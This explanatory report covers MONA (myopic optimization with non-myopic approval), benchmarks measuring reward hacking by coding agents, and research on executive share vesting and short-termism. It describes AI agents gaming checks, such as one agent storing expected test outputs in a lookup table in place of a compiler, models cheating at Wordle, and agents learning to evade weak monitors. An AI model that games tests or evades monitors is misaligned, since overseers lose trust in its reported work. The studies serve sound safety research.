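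Farquhar and colleagues also report an experiment that didn't work. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried such arrangements but never settled on one, so MONA had no lasting exploit to prevent. In the successful experiments, the researchers had designed the tasks to make an exploit attractive and easy to recognise. The results show that ordinary training can produce multi-step exploits and that a one-step objective can prevent them, but they don't measure how common such exploits are in everyday training.

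### When the overseer sees the outcome

The protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. One seemingly sensible method is to let another agent finish the task and approve the first action if the result is good. The researchers tried this on the loan task. A frozen model, one that training no longer changed, read the agent's summary and made the decision. The researchers then used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary.

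Although the agent still optimized only one step, the exploit came back, and nationality again influenced the loan decisions. The agent couldn't coordinate with its later self, because a frozen model now made the decision, but it could learn what kind of summary led that model to the rewarded answer. In terms of the diagram, the researchers had added a path from the summary, through the decision, to the approval.

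Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways of producing approval, listed here roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task personally | The agent can't learn plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next | The agent can still make an action look better than it is |
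| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from an exploit |
| Finishes the task personally, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting reward | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing an exploit unknowingly |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and judges the results | A perfect simulator would create much the same incentives as ordinary training |
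| Lets the agent finish the task in reality and repeats the calculations of ordinary training | There is no protection left |

The main experiments used the second method, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be the right choice in many cases. It is less restrictive than the first because people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have produced. The frozen model resembles the fourth method, with a model in place of the overseer. The overseer must not check how an action turned out, but can take as long as necessary to predict its result. The overseer can also ask the agent to explain the action, although this gives the agent another chance to mislead.

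MONA conflicts with hindsight feedback, which Farquhar and colleagues argue makes multi-step exploits possible. They regard the sycophancy that Liang and colleagues tackled with hindsight as a single-step exploit, which MONA was never meant to prevent. They would rather keep foresight approval and address single-step exploits in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools for checking answers.

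The two sets of experiments are compatible because their outcomes differed in quality. In the simulated shop, the outcome was closer to what the designer wanted than the customer's first impression was, and the chatbot couldn't change a product's features. In the loan task, the outcome was a bad proxy because it rewarded decisions that matched biased records, so basing approval on it passed the bias back to the summary. Hindsight is therefore most useful when the outcome is a reliable measure and the agent can't tamper with it. Foresight approval works better when the outcome may look good for reasons the designer would reject.

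In a comment on Farquhar and colleagues' post about MONA, co-author Rohin Shah recommends letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action. This would prevent many silly mistakes, such as approving a click on the wrong link, and Shah thinks it would probably be safe. With a measurement lag of one step, the agent would get some benefit from an action's immediate result, but none from arranging a result twenty steps later.

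### Replacing the ideal overseer with a learned one

In the grid, the approval came from a policy that already had the right answer. A real overseer wouldn't have it, so Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced this approval with a learned version. For comparison, Heath used data released by the original researchers. With ordinary training, the agent exploited the camera in 91.5% of cases and did what the researchers intended in 7.7%. With MONA and ideal approval, it exploited the camera in 0.0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Both results come from the original training runs, so they aren't an independent replication.

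Heath's learned overseer consisted of two simple statistical models. One predicted how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour, and the other how likely it was to lead to the exploit. An action's approval was the difference between the two predictions. In the best run, the agent never exploited the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to exploit it, so good oversight may not be the reason no exploits appeared. Training also lasted only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs, and Heath ran most settings only once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the exploit back. To train the second model, Heath had to know which behaviour counted as the exploit. MONA is supposed to help when nobody knows that, so a learned overseer for an unfamiliar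 exploit would need different training data.

### Whether one-step training produces far-sighted agents

The AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned the value of myopic training in 2020, and Farquhar and colleagues say his criticism informs their own list of limitations. Part of his objection is that an agent can plan far ahead even if its training counts only the next reward. If an overseer approves actions for their long-term usefulness, an agent that works out long-term effects will be better at winning approval, so training could favour the long-term planning it was meant to avoid.

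There is a mathematical version of this point. Let Q(s, a) be the total one-step reward, including approval, for taking action a in situation s. For any such function, an ordinary reward exists that makes the same actions best for an agent with a long horizon:

R = Q(s, a) − γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next situation, and the last term is the highest one-step reward available there. In the invented grid example, the first intended step has a one-step reward of 0.94 and the next has 0.95. With no discounting, the equivalent ordinary reward is 0.94 − 0.95 = −0.01, which is the penalty for taking a step. An agent that planned ahead using these equivalent rewards would choose the same first step as the one-step agent.

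If an overseer could judge every action perfectly, a one-step objective would offer no extra protection, because the designer could convert the approval into an equally good ordinary reward. The case for MONA depends on how agents respond to people's mistakes. In the grid, the designer mistakenly gives a point for the second box. An agent with an 18-step horizon responds to that point from the start of the episode, whereas a one-step agent does so only when a single push would earn it. Mistaken approval can also mislead a one-step agent, but a long exploit requires the overseer to make suitable mistakes at many steps in a row.

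These mistakes may not be independent, though. If an agent writes a political speech one sentence at a time, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the speech to judge whether the first sentence is useful, and an overseer who imagines it in detail may fall for the argument. The overseer would then approve each sentence for the same bad reason. A less detailed prediction would be harder to manipulate but less useful for teaching the agent to write speeches. An overseer good enough to train a very capable agent might therefore need to predict outcomes so well that some of the danger returns.

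Carlsmith argues that training on short episodes can make an agent more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, if the episodes are designed to produce long-term optimization. MONA with far-sighted approval arguably fits that description. An agent with such a goal could use a single action to commit itself to a plan, even though training had never rewarded this. An outer loop that selects agents by their long-run results can also bring back incentives that a one-step objective had removed, as Krueger and colleagues found with their simple agents.

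### What the agent can no longer learn

A one-step objective also prevents the agent from learning good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a brilliant move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a mistake. An expert asked to approve the move in advance would probably have rejected it, so Farquhar and colleagues think it would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. Go has a reliable reward for winning, which makes it safe to reinforce a move that nobody understands. When the reward is unreliable, a surprising action that scores well could be a good plan or an exploit.

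An agent trained to look only one step ahead can do more than copy its overseer. Suppose the approval for each action is the exact value of taking it and then letting a human expert take over. The agent then picks whichever action would be best if the expert did everything afterwards. The expert's own choice is always one of the options, so the agent can't do worse than the expert overall, and it does better wherever another action has a higher value. If the approval instead assumes that the best possible policy takes over, the agent learns that policy. Both results assume that the overseer estimates these values correctly, which is the hard part in practice.

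Estimating an action's future value also takes a lot of work. Under ordinary training, a developer can wait to see whether an email gets a useful reply and let the algorithm assign credit to earlier actions. Under MONA, someone has to judge the email when the agent sends it. If a task lasts for years, even ordinary training would need predictions, because nobody can wait that long for a reward. But if a task takes an hour, the developer could wait for the outcome, so MONA gives up useful information.

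Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for systems whose plans people can't evaluate, or for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still find and fix most exploits. But they warn against making a weak monitor part of the reward in ordinary training, because the agent can learn to evade the monitor instead of behaving better. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply.

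Recent training methods still rely on outcomes. In *Self-Credit* (2026), an agent attempts the same task several times, taking many actions each time, and receives a reward for each complete attempt. *TRACE* (2026) keeps the reward for final success and adds feedback on individual turns so that an agent can learn from partial progress. It also describes earlier work that rewards a reasoning step by how much it raises the chance of a correct final answer. Farquhar and colleagues rule out feedback derived from outcomes in this way, even if the agent receives it after every step. Frequent feedback makes learning easier, but it doesn't shorten the optimization horizon if later rewards still train earlier actions.

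Testing MONA on more capable agents would show how much it reduces their performance. According to Shah, the team tried more realistic settings at the start of the project but had trouble getting even ordinary multi-step training to work on language models. Shah expected that this had since become easier, but said most of the team had moved on to other work.

### Exploits that fit into one step

MONA does not prevent single-step exploits, such as recognising each test in the programming task and returning the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues saw this in some cases, but it didn't maximise the final reward because the programs were too long. The reward subtracted 0.002 per character, so 500 extra characters would have cancelled out a perfect test score. The good result in this experiment therefore depended on a length penalty as well as the one-step objective.

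MONA assumes that single-step exploits are easier to detect and usually less harmful than multi-step ones, because one action is less likely than a long series to lead to a situation that people have never seen before. Whether this is true depends on the size of a step. A single reply or a single request to a website is a natural step, but a designer could also count a whole afternoon's work as one. MONA would then optimize everything the agent did that afternoon, including any tampering with the scoring, as a single step.

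Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step small enough that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and that it can't do unacceptable damage on its own. For a highly capable agent, that could mean very short steps and many judgements. Coding agents now often work for hours before a person looks at the result, so what the overseer sees as a single piece of work can contain a long series of actions.

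## Reward hacking as tasks get longer

A coding agent that works for hours can write more code than anyone has time to read, so developers often judge the result with automatic tests. Those tests are a proxy for whether the program works, and several recent measurements suggest that the proxy gets worse as programs grow.

A long task can have a short measurement lag. For example, a computer can start testing a 50,000-line program as soon as the agent finishes it. An agent doing a long task can also have a short optimization horizon, because it can work through thousands of steps even if its training rewarded each step separately.

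### Visible tests and hidden tests

*SpecBench* consists of 30 programming tasks. Their reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines of code, for a program that reads the JSON data format, to about 110,000, for an operating system kernel. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests, which it can run while it works. The researchers then run hidden tests on the finished program.

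Each visible test checks one feature, and the hidden tests combine features. For a database, separate visible tests check whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the results. A hidden test might require all three in one query. The specification requires such combinations, and the reference solutions pass both sets of tests.

The researchers define the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests at every length, but the gap grew with the size of the program. Its 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 or 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones.

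Size alone is a poor predictor of the gap. The trend's R², the share of the variation it accounts for, was only 0.21. The longer tasks also differed from the shorter ones in other ways. Most of the tasks below 10,000 lines used the programming language Python, but none of those with 25,000 lines or more did. And the visible tests didn't keep pace with the code:

| Size of reference solution | Average lines | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
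|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10,000 lines | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
| Above 25,000 lines | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

Sparser tests could widen the gap even if length itself had no effect. The researchers checked this by adding visible tests that combined features. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, although that task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth nine points. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others.

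### Gaming or inability

Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, although their visible scores were almost the same. This suggests that part of the gap comes from inability. If an agent tries to build a working database and fails, the designer will be unhappy with the program but has no reason to object to how the agent earned its score.

An honest but imperfect programmer could produce the same trend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent fixes every fault the visible tests reveal, and that each connection between two features then has a 90% chance of working. A hidden test that relies on one connection passes 90% of the time, one that relies on five passes 59% of the time, and one that relies on ten passes 35% of the time. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates grows from 10 percentage points to 65 as programs become more interconnected, even though the agent isn't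 gaming the tests.

*SpecBench* found examples of both. On the C compiler task, one agent stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table and looked them up instead of writing a compiler. It scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. On a database task, agents wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. One such program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. This second kind of failure, which the researchers don't consider deliberate, was much more common than deliberate exploits.

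They also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude had written under human supervision, using a different set of more than 900 tests. It scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Agents working alone on the same task had a median gap of 55 points. Most of the supervised compiler's failures came from accepting invalid programs. The tests used during its development contained only valid programs, so they hadn't revealed this fault. This compiler is longer than any of the reference solutions, so a long program doesn't necessarily have a large gap.

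### More attempts at the same task

An agent can also spend longer on a task without the task getting longer. In *SpecBench*, an outer program repeatedly asked the agent to revise its code, and some versions of this search kept the code with the best visible score. The typical gap never disappeared as the search went on, and the largest gaps often grew.

The lookup table shows how this can happen. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search selected the table because its visible score was higher, although a person who wanted a compiler would have kept the earlier version.

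*SpecBench* also reports an earlier study by the same team, which measured the effect of a longer search. Agents were given 43 tasks that involved speeding up small programs for graphics chips. The proxy was the speed of the program on its own, and the real goal was to speed up the training of a whole AI model. The share of tasks with a better proxy score exceeded the share with a real improvement by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. The tasks were the same in both cases, so this result concerns the amount of optimization, not task length.

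### Chains of dependent steps

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) varied length more directly by linking steps into chains, so that each step needed the results of earlier ones. The 13 models worked on tasks such as cleaning data or tracing a fault through log files. They rarely cheated in chains of one or two steps and cheated moderately more often in chains of three or four. The rate jumped at five steps and then levelled off.

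Thaman attributes the jump to a change in the checks. In every kind of job, the agent can check its own work on the first four steps, but the fifth is the first that the grader judges on hidden data. If so, the agents cheated more because they could no longer tell whether honest work would pass, and the number of steps mattered less. Moving the hidden check to the second step would test this. The evidence is thin. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, so one exploit changes its rate at that length by 20 percentage points.

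In a second comparison, the possible exploits stayed the same but honest work took longer. Successful honest runs needed a median of 23 tool calls, such as running a command or opening a file, instead of 12. All 13 models cheated more on the harder versions. The cheating rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The harder versions also had tighter limits on time and memory, so extra work may not be the only cause. Thaman attributes the increase to exploits becoming attractive when they are simpler than the honest solution. Closing off the shortcuts cut the average cheating rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and barely reduced the success rate.

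Longer sessions also give an agent more time to discover an exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a way to find the hidden answer. The three models that cheated often needed several games to discover how, and then almost always cheated again. For illustration, suppose an agent has a 10% chance of discovering the trick in each game and always uses it from then on. It will cheat in 10% of single-game sessions but in about 41% of the games in ten-game sessions, even though it is no more inclined to look for a trick in the longer sessions.

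### Attempted exploits on very long tasks

*SWE-Marathon* tested 13 combinations of model and agent software on 20 tasks, running each combination five times per task, for 1,300 runs in total. It estimates that the tasks would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Every combination solved fewer than 30% of them.

An AI judge read the record of each run and found attempted exploits in 13.8% of them. In 10.2% of runs, the agent submitted work that contained an exploit. There was at least one attempt on 15 of the 20 tasks. None of the exploits the judge found earned a reward, partly because the designers had searched for weaknesses before release and added several layers of checks. The judge could miss an exploit that left no trace, so the true rates may be higher, and an undetected exploit could have earned a reward.

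Attempts at reward hacking used between 5% and 45% as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as honest runs on the same task. This fits Thaman's explanation, since an exploit that takes little work looks better when honest work is long and likely to fail. But on the same tasks, GPT-5.5 submitted exploits in 26% of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5% and MiniMax M2.7 in none, so long tasks evidently don't push every model towards cheating. Because all the tasks were long, *SWE-Marathon* can't show whether the same models would have cheated less on short ones.

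### Training with more turns or a different discount factor

All these studies tested finished models, so they can't show whether training with a longer horizon produces more gaming. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models that share the same initial training and found gaming rates of 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, which learned mainly through reinforcement learning. But the rest of their training differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon.

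The MONA experiments isolated the effect of delay, but the ones with language models had only two actions per episode. Other researchers have varied the number of turns or the discount factor in larger training runs, but few also measured reward hacking.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) found that task length had little effect in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a counselling chatbot on a reward model that predicted which replies psychologists would prefer, and used a separate test, MindEval, to estimate the real quality of its conversations. When the chatbot wrote one reply at a time, its reward kept rising, but its MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%.

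In the second version, the chatbot wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and training gave each reply the average score of all the replies. The reward model was now given the chatbot's earlier replies, so it could have penalised the repetition. But the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and some of the same habits appeared, such as asking several questions at once.

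These habits raise the score of a single reply, so they are single-step exploits, and a longer horizon gives no obvious reason to use or avoid them. The result therefore provides little evidence about exploits that need several turns. The second version also used a new simulated patient, so the horizon wasn't the only change.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) came close to a direct test in *Dr. Kernel*. They trained a model to write fast programs for graphics chips, with up to three attempts at each program and a reward after every attempt. They compared three attempts with one, and a discount factor of 1 with 0. With a discount factor of 0, training credited each attempt only with its own reward, as in MONA but without the overseer's approval. The model's first attempts became much worse because training no longer rewarded them for helping later ones.

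Liu and colleagues report the speed and correctness of the programs for each variant, but not how often each one cheated. In a separate analysis, their final model's cheating rate fell from about 20% to 3% during training. A check withheld the reward from programs that never ran their new code, so this fall is not evidence of how the horizon affects cheating.

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) looked at discounting on the much smaller scale of single words. A model whose reward depended partly on the length of its reasoning had learned to repeat itself on hard questions. A penalty for repetition worked best when it applied to the repeated words instead of the whole answer. This supports using a short horizon for the penalty, so that it stays close to the repeated words, but not for every reward.

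How training combines later rewards may matter as well as how many it counts. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes research on models that score each step of an agent's reasoning. Adding up the later scores was a main cause of hacking, and counting only the lowest one reduced it substantially. Suppose one chain of reasoning scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores 0.6 on all three steps. The first has the higher total, 1.9 to 1.8, but the second ranks higher if only the lowest score counts, because high scores on other steps can't make up for a bad one.

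Other training studies leave out one half of the question or the other:

- Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, rewarded agents for the result of a whole attempt. On a coding task, that reward rose by 0.331 while the average quality of individual steps fell by 0.097. The trained agents were better at recovering from errors, so the fall isn't necessarily gaming. They also varied the number of turns in training but didn't measure hacking.
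- *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raised the limit on steps from 6 to 16 for tasks that need only four, and measured performance alone.
- *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) observed hacking early in training when most of the reward depended on the last turn. The remedy was to give the agent fewer kinds of action, not fewer turns.
- Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, studied hacking within single answers and left training with several turns to future work.

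### What a direct test would hold fixed

No experiment among these changes only a language model's horizon over many turns and counts the exploits that result. Such an experiment would need to keep the other quantities fixed, and so would a training experiment on task length or measurement lag:

| What changes | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|
| Optimization horizon | The starting model, the tasks, the number of turns, the rewards and the amount of training |
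| Task length | The horizon, the number of tests per feature, the programming language and the success rate of honest work |
| Measurement lag | The task, the tests, the horizon and the agent's opportunities to tamper in the meantime |

The success rate of honest work is the hardest of these to control, because longer tasks are usually harder. Researchers could address this by building long tasks out of many easy pieces. They would also need to tell whether an agent gamed the tests or lacked the skill to do the task. To check, they could let a second copy of the agent see the hidden tests while it works. If that copy built a program that also passed new tests it had not seen, the first copy probably did not fail for lack of skill.

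Each exploit should need a known number of steps, as blocking the camera with boxes did in the MONA grid. If a longer horizon causes multi-step gaming, an exploit that needs five turns should become common only when training counts rewards at least five turns ahead, while single-step exploits should appear at every horizon. The comparison would also have to account for skill, because a lack of exploits might only reflect a lack of skill, as with Heath's agent. Liu and colleagues' model, for example, wrote worse first attempts with a discount factor of 0.

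## Executive pay and the date shares can be sold

Researchers can use executive pay contracts to test how delay affects behavior, a test still missing from AI training. Company boards decide years in advance when executives may sell their shares, so researchers can compare a company's actions when its chief executive is about to sell with its actions when the sale is years away.

A share grant gives an executive shares they can't sell until the shares vest. A stock option, the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, vests in a similar way. Some grants vest all at once and others in yearly instalments. *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Huang, 2022) reports a median vesting period of three years for shares and four for options in its sample of US companies.

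Executives have good reasons to sell once their shares vest. Their salary and career already depend on the company, so keeping their savings there too is risky. Vesting shares can also bring a tax bill. Many companies require executives to keep a minimum holding, so some can't sell anything until more shares vest. The sale price settles what the executive earns from those shares, whatever happens to the company afterwards, so the measurement takes place on the day of the sale.

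### The weight on today's price

Edmans (2019), in *The Long-Term Effects of Short-Term Incentives*, writes the executive's objective as

α[ωP + (1 − ω)V]

Here α is the number of shares the executive owns, P is today's share price and V is the long-term value of a share. The executive will soon sell a fraction ω of the shares and keep the remaining 1 − ω. Doubling α doubles both what the executive gains from a high price today and what they lose from damage to the company later. Giving an executive more shares therefore doesn't make them more far-sighted unless it also lowers ω.

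Longer vesting lowers ω, as an example with invented numbers shows. An executive receives the same number of shares every year and sells each grant as soon as it vests. With three-year vesting, one of the three grants they hold is always about to vest, so ω is a third. With five-year vesting, it is a fifth. The executive can make either of two cuts in customer service. Each lowers long-term value by $1 a share, but the first raises today's price by $3 and the second by $5.

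| When the shares vest | ω | Executive's gain per share from the $3 cut | Executive's gain per share from the $5 cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years after the grant | 1/3 | +$0.33 | +$1.00 |
| 5 years after the grant | 1/5 | −$0.20 | +$0.20 |
| 7 years after the grant | 1/7 | −$0.43 | −$0.14 |
| All at once, when the executive leaves | 1 | +$3.00 | +$5.00 |

Lengthening the vesting period from three years to five prevents the first cut but not the second. Some shares still vest every year, so ω falls but stays above zero. If all the shares vest on the executive's last day, ω jumps to 1.

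### Inflating earnings that investors already discount

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers can have a reason to inflate earnings even when they fool nobody. Many economists had thought that investors wouldn't pay more for a company that raised its earnings by cutting customer service, because investors who understood the executive's incentives would see through the increase.

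Suppose investors expect every manager to inflate earnings by $10 million. A manager whose company earned $100 million reports $110 million, and investors correctly subtract $10 million. But if the manager reports an honest $100 million, investors still subtract $10 million and conclude that the company earned only $90 million. If investors expected honesty instead, a manager who inflated earnings by $10 million would convince them that the company had earned $110 million. Inflating raises the share price in both cases, so every manager does it. Investors end up valuing the company correctly, but the company has given up good investments for nothing. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma.

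In Stein's model, earnings have a lasting part, which drifts from year to year, and a temporary part, which is luck. Investors see only the total. The manager can secretly add an amount b to this year's earnings by giving up c(b) next year. The first dollar costs 1 + r next year, where r is the return that shareholders require. Each further dollar costs more, because the manager has to sacrifice better and better investments. Shareholders want b to be zero.

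Inflating earnings by one more dollar affects the manager in three ways. The company earns a dollar more now. Investors raise their forecast for every future year by λ, the weight they put on current earnings, which adds λ/r to the price of the shares the manager is about to sell. Next year's earnings then fall by c′(b), the cost of the last dollar, but the manager bears this only on the shares they keep. The manager stops when the gains equal the loss:

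c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − ω) · (1 + ωλ/r)

Stein writes π for the fraction sold, which plays the same role as ω. Subtracting 1 from c′(b) gives the hurdle rate, the return that an investment must offer before the manager will keep it. These are the hurdle rates when shareholders require 10%:

| Fraction the manager will sell | Hurdle rate if λ = 0.1 | Hurdle rate if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
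| 1% | 12% | 17% |
| 5% | 22% | 45% |
| 10% | 34% | 83% |

If the manager sold a third of the holding, the second column would reach 340%, which is hard to believe for a real company, so the formula is more useful for predicting the direction of the effect than its size. It implies, for example, that young companies should suffer less from this problem than mature ones, because investors learn little about a start-up's future from its current earnings.

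The manager also has to be able to hide the cut. Investors would notice a cancelled factory, but they can't easily separate spending on customer loyalty from ordinary running costs. Stein therefore expected managers to be least likely to cut the investments that appear most clearly in the accounts, which makes the theory hard to test with accounting data. Later studies mostly measured research and capital spending, so they may have missed some of the cuts that are easiest to hide.

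### Investment when shares vest

In *Equity Vesting and Investment*, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016) compared each company with itself at other times, using the value of shares and options due to vest in each quarter. Their data covered 26,724 company-quarters. The value due to vest depends mostly on grants made several years earlier. Comparing executives by how many shares they sold would be misleading, because a chief executive who knows that business is about to get worse may sell shares and cut investment for that reason alone.

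When vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, chief executives sold about $140,000 more in shares that quarter, 16% above the average. Growth in research and net capital spending was lower by an annualized 0.2% of the company's assets. That is 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets, or about $1.8 million a year for a company of median size. The average chief executive had $785,000 of equity vesting in a quarter and $5.7 million that would vest later, so most had a lot to lose from seriously damaging the company.

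A company usually announces a quarter's earnings after the quarter ends, which could be too late for an executive who wants to sell shares during the quarter. But in quarters when more equity vested, companies were more likely to tell investors to expect good earnings, and analysts raised their forecasts. Chief executives concentrated their sales in the days after this guidance. Their companies were also more likely to beat analysts' forecasts by a narrow margin, but no more likely to beat them by a wide one.

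There are two other possible explanations for the spending cuts. Boards may have scheduled shares to vest when they expected fewer good investments. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that the link remained when the researchers counted only grants at least two years old, since a board would have had to forecast a particular quarter that far ahead. Alternatively, chief executives may have been spending too much, and having a reason to care about the share price improved their decisions. If they were cutting waste, one might expect costs or sales growth to improve, but the researchers found no improvement in either. This evidence is indirect, and Edmans later said that the study couldn't support strong claims about cause or efficiency.

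The claims had already become more cautious before publication. The 2013 draft, *Equity Vesting and Managerial Myopia*, used annual data and had "myopia" in its title. It reported a fall in research growth equal to 37% of the average growth rate. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 11%, which is a change measured against a level rather than against an average change. Measured against the average level of research spending, the draft's effect was 2%, or about $1 million a year.

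*The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) models companies whose value has just fallen. Managers know whether the problem is temporary, but investors don't. Managers whose company has a temporary problem cut investment to raise earnings and show that the company is financially strong, though the strongest companies don't need to. Unlike in Stein's model, investors learn something true from the cut, but the company still underinvests.

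### Buybacks and mergers

It is hard to tell whether a cancelled research project would have been profitable, so Edmans, Fang and Huang studied share buybacks and acquisitions, which are easier to judge afterwards. Both can raise the share price at first.

A company that buys back its shares at $20 when they are worth $15 transfers $5 a share from the remaining shareholders to the sellers. If the price later falls, the buyback was a bad deal for the remaining shareholders even if it didn't cause the fall. Mergers are large enough to cause much of the later change in the share price.

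Edmans, Fang and Huang found in monthly data for 2006 to 2015 that when vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a buyback that month was 1.2 percentage points higher, against an average of 24.5%. The chance of announcing a merger was 0.2 points higher, against an average of 5.7%. Their 2019 draft used quarterly data and estimated larger effects on later returns. The table shows how returns relative to the market differed, in percentage points, when vesting equity was one standard deviation higher.

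| Period | Buybacks, 2019 draft | Buybacks, 2022 | Mergers, 2019 draft | Mergers, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two quarters around the event, annualised | +0.61 | Not comparable | +1.47 | Not comparable |
| First year after | −1.11 | −0.44 | −0.79 | −0.25 |
| Second year after | −0.75 | −0.44 | −0.37 (not significant) | −0.24 |

In the 2019 draft, the lower returns lasted two years after buybacks and four after mergers. The 2022 version found a further drop of 0.19 points in the third year after buybacks, and lower returns for four years after mergers when it compared the companies with similar ones. It also found higher returns in the month before a buyback, so these companies don't seem to have been buying when their shares were cheap. The two versions measure vesting over different periods, which may explain part of the difference in size.

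Chief executives tended to sell their own shares shortly after a buyback. Someone who thought the shares were cheap would seem to have little reason to buy them with the company's money and sell their own. Edmans, Fang and Huang suggest banning such sales for a short time after a buyback. Companies whose chief executives had more vesting equity also wrote down the value of their acquisitions more often, a sign that they had paid too much.

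The software company Bazaarvoice is an extreme example. In June 2012 it bought PowerReviews, which its executives privately described as its main competitor. Bazaarvoice's share price rose above $20, and its officers and directors sold $90 million of shares. In January 2013 the US Department of Justice sued to undo the merger. Bazaarvoice had to sell PowerReviews, and its own share price fell below $7.

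If investors had fully allowed for vesting dates, as they do for inflated earnings in Stein's model, returns should not have been predictably lower afterwards. Edmans, Fang and Huang think investors may overlook these dates because vesting schedules are hard to reconstruct. But the 2013 draft of the investment study found that share prices reacted less to good earnings when more of the chief executive's equity was vesting, so investors may have been partly aware of the problem.

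### When an accounting rule removed the wait

Boards normally choose vesting dates for their own reasons, but a US accounting rule adopted in 2004, FAS 123-R, gave many of them a reason to change those dates, and that reason had little to do with investment. The rule required companies to count the cost of stock options as an expense, including options granted earlier that hadn't yet vested. A company could avoid the charge on old options by letting them vest before the rule applied to it. Ladika and Sautner, in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, studied 723 companies that did so. At those companies, chief executives' incentives from unvested equity fell by 78%.

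The rule applied from each company's first financial year starting after 15 June 2005. A company whose year ended in December had to comply from January 2006, so it needed to bring vesting forward in 2005. One whose year ended in May had until June 2006. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so Ladika and Sautner could check whether each group cut investment in the year when its options were more likely to vest early.

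Early vesting reduced investment by $14 million at the median company, and chief executives who lost more of their long-term incentives made larger cuts. Earnings and share prices then rose for a while. Over the following year, the chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the shares they received.

This is stronger evidence of causation than ordinary vesting schedules provide, because the accounting calendar determined much of the timing. The effect is also much larger than the $1.8 million in the other study, but letting several years of options vest at once is a much bigger change than following the usual schedule. Higher earnings also don't prove that the cancelled investments were good.

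### Close votes on long-term pay

Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, studied changes in the other direction. Shareholders in US companies sometimes vote on proposals to pay executives more in restricted shares, restricted options or other long-term awards. A company where 50.1% vote in favour probably differs little from one where 49.9% do, so comparing companies just either side of the line is almost like running an experiment that assigns long-term pay at random. In 2005, for example, a proposal at the telecommunications company Lucent passed with 50.1% of the vote.

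The researchers found 808 such proposals between 1997 and 2012. They estimated how outcomes changed with the share of votes in favor and looked for a jump at the majority line. On the day of the meeting, share prices rose by 1.14% more at companies where a proposal had narrowly passed than at those where one had narrowly failed, after adjusting for market movements. At the companies where a proposal had narrowly passed, profitability dipped slightly in the first year but was higher later. These companies also spent more on research and obtained more patents, including more that were very successful and more that failed.

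A board that judged the new pay policy after twelve months might have abandoned it because of the first-year dip. The size of the first result, a rise of 1.14%, is harder to accept, because it would be worth about $160 million to the median company in the sample, yet the votes weren't binding and only 65 of them fell within five percentage points of the threshold. A one-day price change also reflects investors' guess about the long term, so the later profits are better evidence.

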